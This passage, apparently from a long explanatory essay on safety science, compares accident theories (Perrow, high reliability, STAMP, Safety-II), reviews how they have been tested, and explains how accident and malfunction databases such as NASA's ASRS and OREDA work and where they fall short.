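Haavik reports two criticisms. The first is the familiar objection that Safety-II cannot define success without first deciding which outcomes to avoid. The second is that resilience engineering is hard to tell apart from high reliability theory, whose researchers were already studying organisations where things went right. He does find some differences. For example, high reliability researchers treat the ability to adapt as part of an organisation's culture, while resilience engineers treat it as belonging to individuals. A study could test these views against each other by moving experienced crews to another plant and seeing whether they still coped well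 with surprises. If the ability belonged to the old plant's culture, the crews should lose much of it.

### Three Mile Island under each theory

Applied to the facts of Three Mile Island, the theories give the following explanations and advice.

| Theory | Why the core melted | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Small failures interacted in a way nobody foresaw, too fast for the operators to understand | Make the design simpler and looser, or stop building such plants |
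| High reliability theory | Earlier failures had not made staff wary, and the operators accepted a simple reading of their instruments | Treat small failures as warnings, and give decisions to whoever knows most |
| STAMP | The operators had a wrong process model, because the panel did not show the valve's real position | Show the real position, and redesign the controls and training that keep the core covered |
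| Resilience engineering and Safety-II | The operators responded as they normally would to a situation that their training did not fit | Study how crews handle ordinary disturbances, and help them adapt |

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Perrow lists "indirect information" among the features of a complex system, an analyst using STAMP would record a lack of feedback, and a follower of Weick might say that the operators accepted too simple an interpretation. All three descriptions fit the same instrument panel, and nobody applying these theories would blame the operators for following their training. Perrow also reports that someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. A high reliability theorist would credit this to expertise and a resilience engineer to adaptation, but both would want plants to arrange for someone new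 to look at the problem.

The theories differ over what a repair would achieve. If engineers fitted a better valve indicator and retrained the operators, STAMP and high reliability theory would predict fewer serious accidents. Perrow would expect those failures to cause less trouble, but he would also expect others to combine eventually, as long as the plant remained complex and tightly coupled. Finding out which prediction is right requires records from many plants over many years.

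Researchers cannot test the theories against each other on one past accident, because each theory can explain an accident that has already happened. They have still put a lot of work into such explanations. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations six perspectives*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies normal accident theory to a train collision at Åsta and a gas blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson used a method based on STAMP for a European benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. Comparing methods on one accident can show that one of them finds more causes, but not that acting on those causes would prevent more accidents.

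### Tests against accident records

Leveson and colleagues roughly test Perrow's grid by comparing it with the accident records of industries. The grid puts nuclear weapons and airliners among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining and many oil refineries and chemical plants have had high accident rates, although Leveson and colleagues place them low on the grid.

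This comparison is not quite fair to Perrow. He lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing and puts them in the same cell as nuclear plants. He also expects mines to have many accidents, but preventable ones caused by a single broken component. His theory is about how often failures combine unexpectedly, which an industry's total accident rate doesn't measure.

However, he makes his claim very hard to test. He says that the best-known disasters after his 1984 book, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. In the purest system accident, he writes, nobody does anything seriously wrong. But investigators can nearly always find a serious mistake once they know the outcome, as one of his own examples shows. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very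 safe shortly before it released toxic gas, then called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. If a disaster is relevant to the theory only when nobody made a serious mistake, the theory's supporters can set aside most disasters.

Perrow also admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, that he might have placed some industries on the grid partly by how often they seemed to have system accidents. If so, the grid would match the accident record because he had used that record to draw it. He proposed testing the grid with more rigorous measures on systems he had not examined.

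Frederick Wolf tried to test normal accident theory on American oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he notes that the theory had been tested very few times since 1984. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf measured complexity by representing a refinery as processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where operators monitor and control the flow. From these he calculated an index of the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions.

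This is better evidence than the grid because Wolf based his index on the plants' design, not on their accidents. He also compared plants within one industry, so their hazards are similar. But a refinery with more units and pipes has more places to leak, so an engineer would expect more leaks there even without Perrow's theory. To support that theory in particular, a study would have to show that complex refineries have more accidents in which failures interact, after allowing for their size. Most releases probably have a simpler cause, such as a corroded pipe.

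Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, also found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases, in a sample of 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997. Chance alone would seldom produce so strong a pattern, but the p-value does not give the size of the effect. If the test was a simple correlation, the coefficient would be about 0.3, and resources would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in releases between refineries. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself.

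*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 US refineries over the same five years, found that capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either releases or injury rates. The spending may still have helped. A refinery may spend more on safety because it has had accidents, which would hide any benefit in this kind of comparison.

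The link with resources doesn't favour Perrow over his rivals either. High reliability researchers recommend spare staff and equipment, which cost money, and Rasmussen and Leveson both expect budget pressure to weaken safety. Wolf tested normal accident theory only against the possibility that its variables make no difference, not against another theory that makes the same prediction.

### Tests of one step in the mechanism

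Perrow's mechanism also includes the claim that complexity makes a system harder to understand, which researchers can test without waiting for accidents. Sammarco tested this claim at a US mining research laboratory by asking 32 people to operate a simulated lighting control system. Each person used a more complex version and a less complex one, with a short break between them. Half started with the more complex version and half with the less complex one, so that practice would not favour either. The participants then rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was.

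Sammarco measured complexity with 15 statistics taken from a diagram of the connections between the system's variables. One is the number of independent paths through the diagram, which is *E* − *N* + 2 for a connected diagram with *E* connections and *N* points. Four points in a single chain have three connections and so one path, while the same four points with seven connections have five paths. Five of the 15 statistics correlated with people's ratings, and all three ratings fell as complexity rose.

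This supports the first part of Perrow's mechanism. However, the experiment measured opinions about a lighting system, not how often such confusion leads to harm. The other theories also would not predict a different result. A follower of Leveson, for example, would also expect people to form worse process models of a more complicated system.

### Direct comparisons between theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan came closer to testing the theories against each other. He examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and asked whether the organisations had behaved as each theory predicted. Based on high reliability theory, he expected effective training, learning from experience and useful back-ups. According to Perrow, Sagan found ineffective training, frequent failures to learn, and group interests taking priority over safety, and judged high reliability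 theory the weaker of the two.

This is a good design because it tests what happens inside an organisation and does not depend on counting disasters. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can support either side. Perrow's supporters can cite how close the country came to a nuclear accident, and La Porte's can reply that the defences held every time. To prevent this, the two sides would have had to agree in advance how many near misses, and of what kind, would count against each theory.

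The dispute over central and local control is easier to study with a survey. In *Authority structure and industrial accidents*, van As (2001) measured how industrial organisations distribute authority and how prone they are to accidents, and reported several significant correlations. His measure of accident-proneness includes mistakes and dangerous attitudes as well as accidents and near misses, so it partly builds in the assumption that careless behaviour leads to accidents. He also began with two general hypotheses that predict opposite effects: that bureaucratic organisations would have fewer accidents, and that inflexible ones would have more. Both are reasonable, but most results would fit at least one of them.

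### The charge of stagnation

Andrew Rae, David Provan and two colleagues argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that weak testing is typical of the whole field. They write that safety researchers "have stopped competing empirically". The systematic reviews they cite found many publications on each theory but few studies of whether interventions based on it work, and most of those studies were poor.

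They judge the field by a standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos assessed research programmes, meaning series of related theories, rather than single papers. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members don't give up, and auxiliary assumptions that they can change when a prediction fails. It is progressive if each new theory predicts something that its predecessors did not, and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It degenerates if its members mainly adjust the assumptions to explain away failures.

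Newton's physics did both. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unknown planet, which they found and named Neptune. They tried similar repairs for Mercury's orbit, but none worked. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit and also made new predictions.

Rae and colleagues apply this standard to three programmes. The first is safety climate, which the psychologist Dov Zohar introduced in 1980. Researchers usually measure it by asking employees how they perceive safety at work. Rae and colleagues find that forty years have produced many questionnaires and commercial programmes, but no series of new, confirmed predictions. They also say that researchers took almost three decades to seriously question whether the questionnaires measure something distinct from job satisfaction or leadership, although critics had already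 raised such problems in the wider study of organisations.

They find that STAMP has barely changed since 2004, although many papers apply it. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method also treats accidents as products of a whole system, and researchers have yet to find a case in which the two models make different, testable predictions. Their third example is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Regulators in many industries rely on safety cases, and researchers have produced notations and guidance for writing them. Yet in a 2016 review, some of the people who had developed these methods still called for research into whether safety cases work.

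These judgements about large literatures come from four researchers, who describe their paper as containing "personal opinions and reasoned arguments". The verdict on STAMP is open to dispute. Dulac and colleagues combined STAMP with a mathematical model of feedback to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. In their model, cuts to safety work cause no accidents at first, so managers grow more confident and cut further. Researchers could test this prediction by checking whether accident rates rise some years after safety budgets fall. But Turner's incubation period implies much the same pattern, so by Lakatos's standard a positive result would count only a little in STAMP's favour.

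STAMP is partly a tool, since Leveson offers it for designing systems as well as for explaining accidents. An engineer might therefore object to expecting a series of novel predictions from it, but a tool still has to do its job better than the alternatives. Two teams could test this by analysing the same design, one with STAMP and one with an older method. A third team could then record which of them had predicted the problems that appeared later.

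### Are accidents too rare for this standard?

Major accidents are so rare that a safety researcher may wait decades for one, which makes theories about them hard to test. Suppose that chemical plants have one serious accident in every 1,000 plant-years, and that a new method halves this rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 68 accidents across its two groups. Collecting them would take roughly 45,000 plant-years in each group. With 500 plants per group, the trial would last about 90 years, too long for a theory's author to see the result.

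The difficulty is much smaller for events that come before an accident. If each plant had one near miss a year and the method halved that rate, a trial with 45 plants per group could detect the effect in one year, as long as the near misses were independent and staff reported them equally well in both groups. Even potentially catastrophic chemical releases are more common than catastrophes. Perrow reports that the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, but without the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly.

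But a method that prevents small events may not prevent large ones, as Manuele's compensation figures suggested. Researchers would have to show that the events they count can lead to the accidents they want to prevent. Theories still need testing, and this difficulty is a reason to test each step separately, as Sammarco did.

Rae and colleagues go further, calling accidents the "least useful objects of investigation" because each one can be interpreted in too many ways to overturn a theory. They want researchers to observe ordinary work, which would give them far more to observe and would suit resilience engineers. But observing work cannot show whether people's habits make accidents less likely unless someone eventually compares those habits with accidents, or at least with their precursors.

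### Plurality or stalemate?

Haavik writes that the field's main debates persist "despite a lack of progress". Perrow's followers and the high reliability researchers argued with each other directly. Researchers in high reliability theory and resilience engineering have mostly ignored each other, which Haavik calls a silent debate. He sees only one side in the debate over Safety-I and Safety-II, because hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label "Safety-I" for their own work. But Leveson and Cooper have criticized Safety-II, so the debate does have another side.

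He suspects that there are deeper differences behind these arguments over what complexity, events and uncertainty are. He may be right, and stating those differences openly could stop researchers from misunderstanding each other. They still would not know whether a plant should delegate a decision or install another pump.

Some of the variety is useful. Perrow is mainly concerned with which systems a society should build, the high reliability researchers with how to run them, and Leveson with how to design them. A government could take advice from all three without contradiction. The variety is less useful where two schools describe similar habits in different words, or where they give opposite advice and neither side's researchers have said what evidence would change their minds.

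The argument about back-ups shows that some of these disputes can be settled. High reliability researchers recommend duplicate equipment, while Perrow warns that duplicates can fail together. *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets, and cold weather affected both. If each seal fails once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 uses. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that cold disables both at once, the risk of losing the pair rises to about 11 in 10,000, mostly because of the cold. Leveson and colleagues conclude that each side is right about a different kind of system, because duplicates protect against random, independent failures but not against design errors. An engineer deciding whether to add a second seal or switch therefore needs to know how often such parts fail together, and can estimate this from failure records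 if they include the causes.

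## How do accident and malfunction databases work?

Accident and malfunction databases differ in who enters the records, which events they include and how closely anyone investigates the causes. An engineer choosing a pump needs records of thousands of routine failures, while an airline that wants to know why a crew misread a chart may learn more from a single thorough investigation.

| Kind of database | Example | What goes in | What it shows best |
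|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated accidents | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Transport accidents that officials have examined | How one accident unfolded, and why |
| Mandatory accident reports | eMARS, in the European Union | Chemical accidents serious enough to meet a legal definition | Which serious accidents happen, and roughly how often |
| Voluntary confidential reports | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Whatever pilots and other aviation staff think worth reporting | Hazards that nobody was looking for |
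| Equipment malfunctions | OREDA, for oil and gas; US licensee event reports, for nuclear plants | Component failures, or plant events that meet set criteria | How often equipment fails, and how close a plant came to an accident |
| Software vulnerabilities | CVE | Flaws in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them | Which products need a repair |

### What each kind can show

After an airliner crashes in the United States, NTSB investigators can examine the wreckage, read the flight recorders and question witnesses at a public hearing. They can explain the accident in far more detail than any reporting form could hold. But such accidents are rare, and Tamuz points out in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) that it is hard to tell from a single one whether a condition that preceded it was a precursor or a coincidence.

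eMARS covers major accidents at European sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The European Environment Agency took it over from the European Commission's research centre in January 2026. National authorities also register the sites, so a reader can divide accidents by sites. The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives a total of 11,059 sites in 2022. EU Reporter puts the average for 2019 to 2022 at under 22 major accidents a year, which is about two for every 1,000 sites.

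Even this rate needs careful interpretation, because it combines fuel depots with power stations and wholesalers. Authorities also report late, and were still sending in reports for 2019 to 2021 when Maureen Wood of the Commission's research centre presented an average of 33 major accidents a year for 2014 to 2018. The United Kingdom, which had about 8% of the sites in 2018, has since left the EU. We therefore can't tell from the two averages alone how much safer the sites became.

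American nuclear plants must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a licensee event report for each event that meets its criteria. Serious events are rare at any one plant, so the Commission's analysts pool the reports from all plants and estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails once in 100 starts, and crews restore power in time in nine cases out of ten, the chance of core damage was one in 1,000. Twenty such events in 1,000 years of plant operation would suggest that this sequence of failures damages a core about once in 50,000 years of operation. Analysts can estimate the frequency of an accident that has not happened this way, but only for sequences of failures they have thought of.

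CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list of software security flaws that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Each flaw gets one identifier, so software makers, customers and security firms know they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in many programs. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers. Every copy of a given version of a program contains the same flaw, so a warning about one copy applies to all of them, which is seldom true of physical equipment such as pumps. To act on the Log4j warning, customers still have to know which of their programs contain the component. Growth in the list doesn't show that software is getting worse, since researchers may be looking harder.

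### Flight 514 and the origin of ASRS

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. According to the NTSB's 1975 accident report, a controller cleared the aircraft for its approach when it was 44 nautical miles out, without mentioning an altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude in the side-view drawing on his chart. He noticed that the overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route towards the airport, but decided that this did not apply because he was not on that route. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet. All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a summary by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs its air traffic controllers.

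Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They later worked out that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. They told their employer, which had started an anonymous reporting programme that January. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United.

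The airline sent its own crews a notice reminding them that they were generally still responsible for their own altitude when cleared for an approach. TWA's pilots did not receive it. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) draws the usual lesson that the airline shared the warning internally because no system existed to pass it on to others.

According to the official record, however, the airline's representative also took the warning to the FAA's control tower at Dulles, and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport. But the airline decided that it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA.

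The FAA had also known of the general problem for years. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the agency in July 1970 that unclear approach clearances were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice about the misunderstanding, but cancelled it six months later. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not been aware of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

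A national database might have let TWA's pilots read about the other crew's narrow escape, which could have saved Flight 514. The crash is therefore good evidence that airlines needed a way to share near misses. It is also an early example of an organisation failing to act on a warning, because the FAA already had the warning that a database would have provided.

Witnesses at the hearing said warnings also went missing because pilots and controllers feared punishment for reporting unsafe conditions. The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975. Because the FAA also punished pilots, it turned to NASA to collect and analyse the reports. NASA began operating ASRS on 15 April 1976, with money from the FAA.

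### One report, from the pilot to an alert

NASA ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and usually receives more than 10,000 a month. Most go no further than the database or a newsletter, but some lead to an alert. *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps from report to alert and includes a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The reporter's identity is confidential, so suppose the notice began with a pilot who mistook a closed area of pavement for a taxiway in the rain and turned onto it without permission.

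The pilot has a good reason to report this mistake: if she sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, though it may still find that she broke a rule. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

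Two analysts read her report within five working days. Many of the analysts are retired pilots or controllers, so they can often tell whether a short description points to something serious. An analyst may call the pilot to ask about the weather or the paint on the ground. They also combine her report with any others about the same event, so that one confusing turn doesn't look like several.

They then remove anything that could identify her or her airline. The top strip of the form, which has her name and the date NASA received it, goes back to her as proof that she reported in time. An analyst codes the event under standard headings so that people can later search for similar ones, and the record is checked again before it enters the public database. Finally, staff destroy the original. Every report gets a broad category, but only those the analysts select go through this full process.

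If the analysts think the markings could mislead other crews, they can send a warning without waiting for the coding. The warning is an alert bulletin when the danger is urgent, or a "For Your Information" notice when it is less so. The Los Angeles warning was a notice. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but accepted that bad weather could make the markings hard to see. It said it would enlarge the painted X on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway.

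NASA ASRS could not have ordered the airport to do this, because it has no authority to correct hazards itself. In a case Tamuz describes, ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right officials at the FAA, and nobody took corrective action until several accidents had occurred.

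By April 2026, NASA ASRS had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, because analysts search the database after an accident for near misses in similar conditions. They have also used it to study cockpit distractions, including coffee. Tamuz credits this work with leading to a rule against non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight.

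### How engineers calculate a failure rate

Engineers usually use malfunction databases to get numerical data. OREDA, which the Norwegian petroleum regulator started in 1981, collects this data for oil and gas equipment. Between seven and eleven oil companies have run it jointly, pooling one record for each piece of equipment, each failure and each maintenance task. OREDA reports data on 39,000 failures and 17,000 pieces of equipment from 278 installations. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OREDA, Satodev and DNV GL collaborate over reliability data* describes an updated edition covering 292 installations and more than 41,000 failures.

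The basic calculation divides the number of failures by the total time the equipment has run:

failure rate = failures ÷ operating hours

Suppose 20 pumps each run for 8,000 hours a year. After five years they have run for a total of 800,000 hours and failed 16 times, a rate of 2 failures per 100,000 hours. An engineer planning a new platform with the same kind of pump would expect each one to fail about once every six years, and could order spare parts accordingly.

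This estimate may be badly wrong if conditions on the new platform are different. Suppose 10 of the 20 pumps moved clean water and failed 4 times in total, while the other 10 moved sandy water and failed 12 times. The clean-water pumps failed once per 100,000 hours and the sandy-water pumps three times. The combined rate is 2, so if all the water on the new platform is sandy, its pumps will fail 50% more often than the engineer planned for.

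One remedy is to use only records from similar conditions, and OREDA's handbooks do break down their rates by application, but smaller groups give less certain rates. Four failures in 400,000 hours give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.6 failures per 100,000 hours. The 2009 OREDA handbook drew on 88 gas turbines and 212 pumps, and OREDA members' equipment operates in places such as the North Sea, Angola and the Caspian. An engineer who wants data only on gas turbines of one size in one climate may find very few.

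The formula also treats all operating hours as equal. A hundred new pumps that run for 1,000 hours each add up to the same total as one pump that runs for 100,000 hours, but only the single pump can show what happens when a pump wears out. The rate also depends on how people use and maintain the pumps. If one company replaces its seals every year and another waits for them to leak, the first will record fewer failures even if their pumps are identical.

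Safety devices need a different calculation because many of them are idle most of the time. Engineers divide a device's failures by the number of times it was tested or needed. Even this calculation would not have revealed the missing padlock at Buncefield if the people who tested the back-up switch had always put its lever back correctly.

### When reports rise and accidents fall

OREDA can calculate a rate because its members record how much equipment they have. A voluntary system such as ASRS has no total for unsafe events, because nobody knows how many events pilots did not report. This missing-denominator problem can make a safer industry look more dangerous.

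Suppose 100 unsafe events happen in one year and staff report 10% of them, so the database receives 10 reports. Managers then make reporting easier and stop punishing people for honest mistakes. The next year, only 60 events happen, but staff report 30% of them, so the database receives 18 reports.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 100 | 60 | −40% |
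| Share that staff reported | 10% | 30% | three times as high |
| Reports in the database | 10 | 18 | +80% |

A manager who sees only the last row will think that the workplace has become much more dangerous. Reports can also fall while events rise. If events rose from 60 to 100 while frightened workers cut their reporting from 30% of events to 10%, the manager would see reports fall from 18 to 10 and might think the workplace had become safer.

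The amount of activity matters as well, so the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × unsafe events per flight × share reported

Any of the three can change. NASA's ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 39% fewer (65,656) in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Its intake grew from about 400 reports a month in the early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023, but this roughly 22-fold increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous.

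Safety staff also have to interpret smaller changes. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a reporting programme for business aviation, and the number of monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), ACSF suggests that the season, better training or safer flying might explain the decline, but that members may also have been reporting less. In its 2026 review, ACSF recommends using such reports to find where risk is concentrated, but says they cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

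An automatic system can sometimes supply the missing number. Since the 1980s, computers in American air traffic control centres have detected when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. If a computer recorded 50 such events and pilots reported five of them, the reporting share would be 10%, and an analyst could track that share from year to year. But the analyst could not learn from the computer's records that two pilots had misheard similar call signs. Tamuz therefore describes a trade-off between reliable counts and detailed explanations, and an industry that wants both needs automatic detection as well as pilot reports.

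### What never reaches the database

Some unsafe events go unreported because nobody notices them, and others because the people involved fix the problem and return to work. Rules about what counts as a reportable event can exclude more. In a case that Tamuz studied, two aircraft came dangerously close over La Guardia airport in New York, but air traffic controllers did not report the near miss because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error.

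Definitions can also separate related events. When aircraft came too close to each other, the FAA recorded either an "operational error" by a controller or a "pilot deviation", depending on whom it held accountable, and kept the two in different databases. An analyst who looked at only one database might miss a confusing route that was leading both pilots and controllers to make mistakes.

At nuclear plants, reporting thresholds strongly affect which problems are recorded and shared. An event that does not meet the criteria for a licensee event report may stay in the plant's own files, where engineers at other plants will not find it. A plant's own threshold for recording problems can also change greatly over time. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, writes that a typical American plant identified more than 2,000 problems a year, of which 90% would have been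 ignored a decade earlier. If so, a plant would have recorded ten times as many problems even if the actual number had not changed.

The contents of a database also depend on who reports. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA ASRS received in February 2026, pilots sent 69%, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each. The number of people in each job may not fully explain this difference. Pilots learn about the system in training and can protect their licences by using it, and Tamuz found that some of their reports were terse notes that seemed to be written only for that protection. A search for maintenance errors will find relatively few, but this does not mean that they are rare.

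### Hindsight and the choice of a code

An analyst who codes an event usually knows how it ended, which makes the right course of action look more obvious than it was at the time. After the near miss at Dulles in October 1974, the airline went over the chart with several of its pilots. They all read it correctly, which helped persuade the airline that it did not need to recommend changes. But the pilots were reviewing the chart for their employer, probably aware that something had gone wrong, rather than flying through cloud towards an airport. A better test would have been to give crews the same clearance in a simulator without warning them about the trap.

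The findings on Flight 514 would also be hard to fit on a form. The NTSB gave the crew's early descent as the probable cause, and attributed their decision to unclear air traffic procedures. It also criticised the chart and the FAA's slow response. If the form allows only one cause, one coder may choose "crew error" and another "procedures", and both could cite the report in support. Counts of these codes will therefore reflect the coders' choices as well as the accidents.

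Carroll's account of a heater fire at a chemical plant shows the same difficulty. Maintenance staff had adopted a new cleaning method that left coke, a carbon deposit, inside the tubes. Operators had changed how they fired the heater, which moved the hottest spots away from the temperature sensors. The fire would not have happened without both changes, and neither group had checked the consequences of its own. "Maintenance" and "operation" would each be an accurate code, but either one alone would hide the most useful lesson, which is that somebody should have been reviewing such changes together.

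A form that allows several causes reduces this problem. Having two people separately code the same sample of events also helps, because frequent disagreement shows which categories are unreliable. Hindsight may still bias the coding under either method, because coders may know the outcome. Keeping the reporter's own description beside the codes at least lets a later reader code the event differently.

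### Learning, blame and the courts

The people who know most about a mistake are often those whom a regulator, employer or court might blame for it. A pilot in a near midair collision could once choose between two federal reporting systems with opposite incentives. Tamuz writes that the FAA could use a report to its own system to take action against the pilot who filed it. If the pilot reported the same event to NASA, immunity rules could apply.

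One drawback of immunity is that the public may reasonably expect a regulator to punish people who endanger others. The FAA limits this drawback by excluding deliberate violations from the immunity it grants for ASRS reports. Fear of a fine can discourage a pilot from knowingly breaking a rule, but it does much less to prevent a mistake she doesn't know she is making. The FAA therefore loses little deterrence by not punishing honest mistakes, and it gains information it would otherwise seldom receive.

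Lawsuits create a similar conflict after an accident. A company that may have to pay damages has lawyers with reason to dispute any account that blames it, and Tamuz notes that the fight over liability can obscure the real causes. American law partly addresses this by barring NTSB reports from civil lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use many of the facts investigators collect.

Confidentiality also makes some lessons harder to apply. Nuclear industry bulletins usually name a contact whom engineers at other plants can call, and Carroll thinks this contact is often more useful than the written entry. ASRS can't provide a contact because its staff destroy the reporter's details. They also remove the airline's name, so an airline's managers can't use the public database to discover that several confused crews were all following that airline's procedures.

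Programmes inside an airline can fill this gap. American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA set one up in the 1990s, in which pilots report to a committee that represents all three. The FAA issues only a reprimand for an unintentional violation, and the airline can change its procedures or retrain the pilot. However, an event that happens once at each of ten airlines may look like an isolated mistake to all of them. Pilots don't always have to choose between the two systems, because NASA ASRS also accepts reports electronically from airline programmes. A crew that descended too early at Dulles, for example, could warn its own airline and all the others with one report.

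## Why did Perrow doubt that sharing failures stops them?

Perrow admired ASRS. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued with an afterword in 1999), he writes that he used its reports in his own research and saw no reason to doubt their overall accuracy. He was struck by the pilots' readiness to admit mistakes, and thought a similar, almost anonymous system would be "extremely beneficial" for nuclear power and shipping. But he doubted that reporting could do enough in the systems that worried him most.

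### What Perrow thought reporting could do

In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), Perrow advises organisations that run risky systems to set up formal feedback on errors and reward the people who contribute. He puts even more weight on giving outsiders a larger role in investigating accidents and deciding what the organisation should change.

Perrow also includes feedback in his account of "error-avoiding" systems, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) summarises. People in such a system have long experience of its most dangerous phase, collect information on errors, and work for organisations that control their members. Powerful people use the system themselves, and many firms, regulators and interest groups surround it. If any of these features is missing, Perrow calls the system "error-neutral" or "error-inducing". Air travel is a good example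 of an error-avoiding system, since chief executives and members of Congress fly often and have a personal interest in landing safely.

Shipping was Perrow's main example of an error-inducing system. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Normal Accidents*, he found that shipping could use much of the technology that had made flying safer, such as traffic control, but did not. Insurance can also make shipowners complacent, because preventing a loss may cost them more than insuring against it.

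The official records of shipping accidents were also less reliable than Perrow had assumed. After his book came out, his graduate student Leo Tasca compared government reports on four ship collisions with the evidence from the lawsuits that followed. In each case the investigators had neglected the factors that would make the shipowner liable, and the court in effect overturned their finding. A database containing those reports would have spread the wrong lessons. Perrow had used one of the four cases in his book. The cases show why he wanted outsiders involved, though four collisions that led to large lawsuits can't establish how common such bias is.

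Perrow argued in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that governments and businesses can always do more to prevent serious accidents, but that some complex systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

### His argument in four premises

Perrow's reasons are scattered across several works, and he mostly offers them to explain accidents, not to assess databases. Applied to the sharing of failures, they can be reconstructed as four premises:

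- Serious accidents in complex systems come from combinations of failures that no record contains.
- Added safeguards create new interactions.
- The people who could act on a warning often do not bear the losses.
- Organisations tolerate known faults when production is at stake.

The premises about combinations and safeguards imply that sharing cannot prevent some accidents, however hard everyone tries. Those about losses and production imply only the weaker claim that people often fail to use what they know. Perrow distinguishes these cases in his own theory by reserving the term "normal accident" for the unavoidable kind. He says that accidents starting with one failed component are far more common and that organisations could prevent them.

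### How many combinations are there?

Combinations of failures are hard to record because there are so many of them. A plant with 1,000 parts can have 1,000 different single failures, 499,500 pairs of failures (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and about 166 million triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). If engineers filed 10,000 reports a year, each on a different triple, they would need more than 16,000 years to cover all the triples.

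In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) argues that engineers learn very little from normal accidents. He reasons that if a billion different combinations of failures each have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given period, we should expect an accident but not the same accident twice. Assuming the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If one happens and engineers make it impossible, the chance of an accident over the next period of the same length is still about 63%, because 999,999,999 combinations remain. Engineers also learn nothing new about valves when one sticks, because they already know that valves sometimes stick.

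One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck that some charts of the Mississippi showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. When firefighters later opened a door, three "empty" gas cylinders blew up just inside. They thought the oil was still giving off explosive gas, so they stopped fighting the fire in that part of the ship. Perrow doubts that a rule against keeping cylinders there would have made the ship much safer, since nobody can know where the next fire will be.

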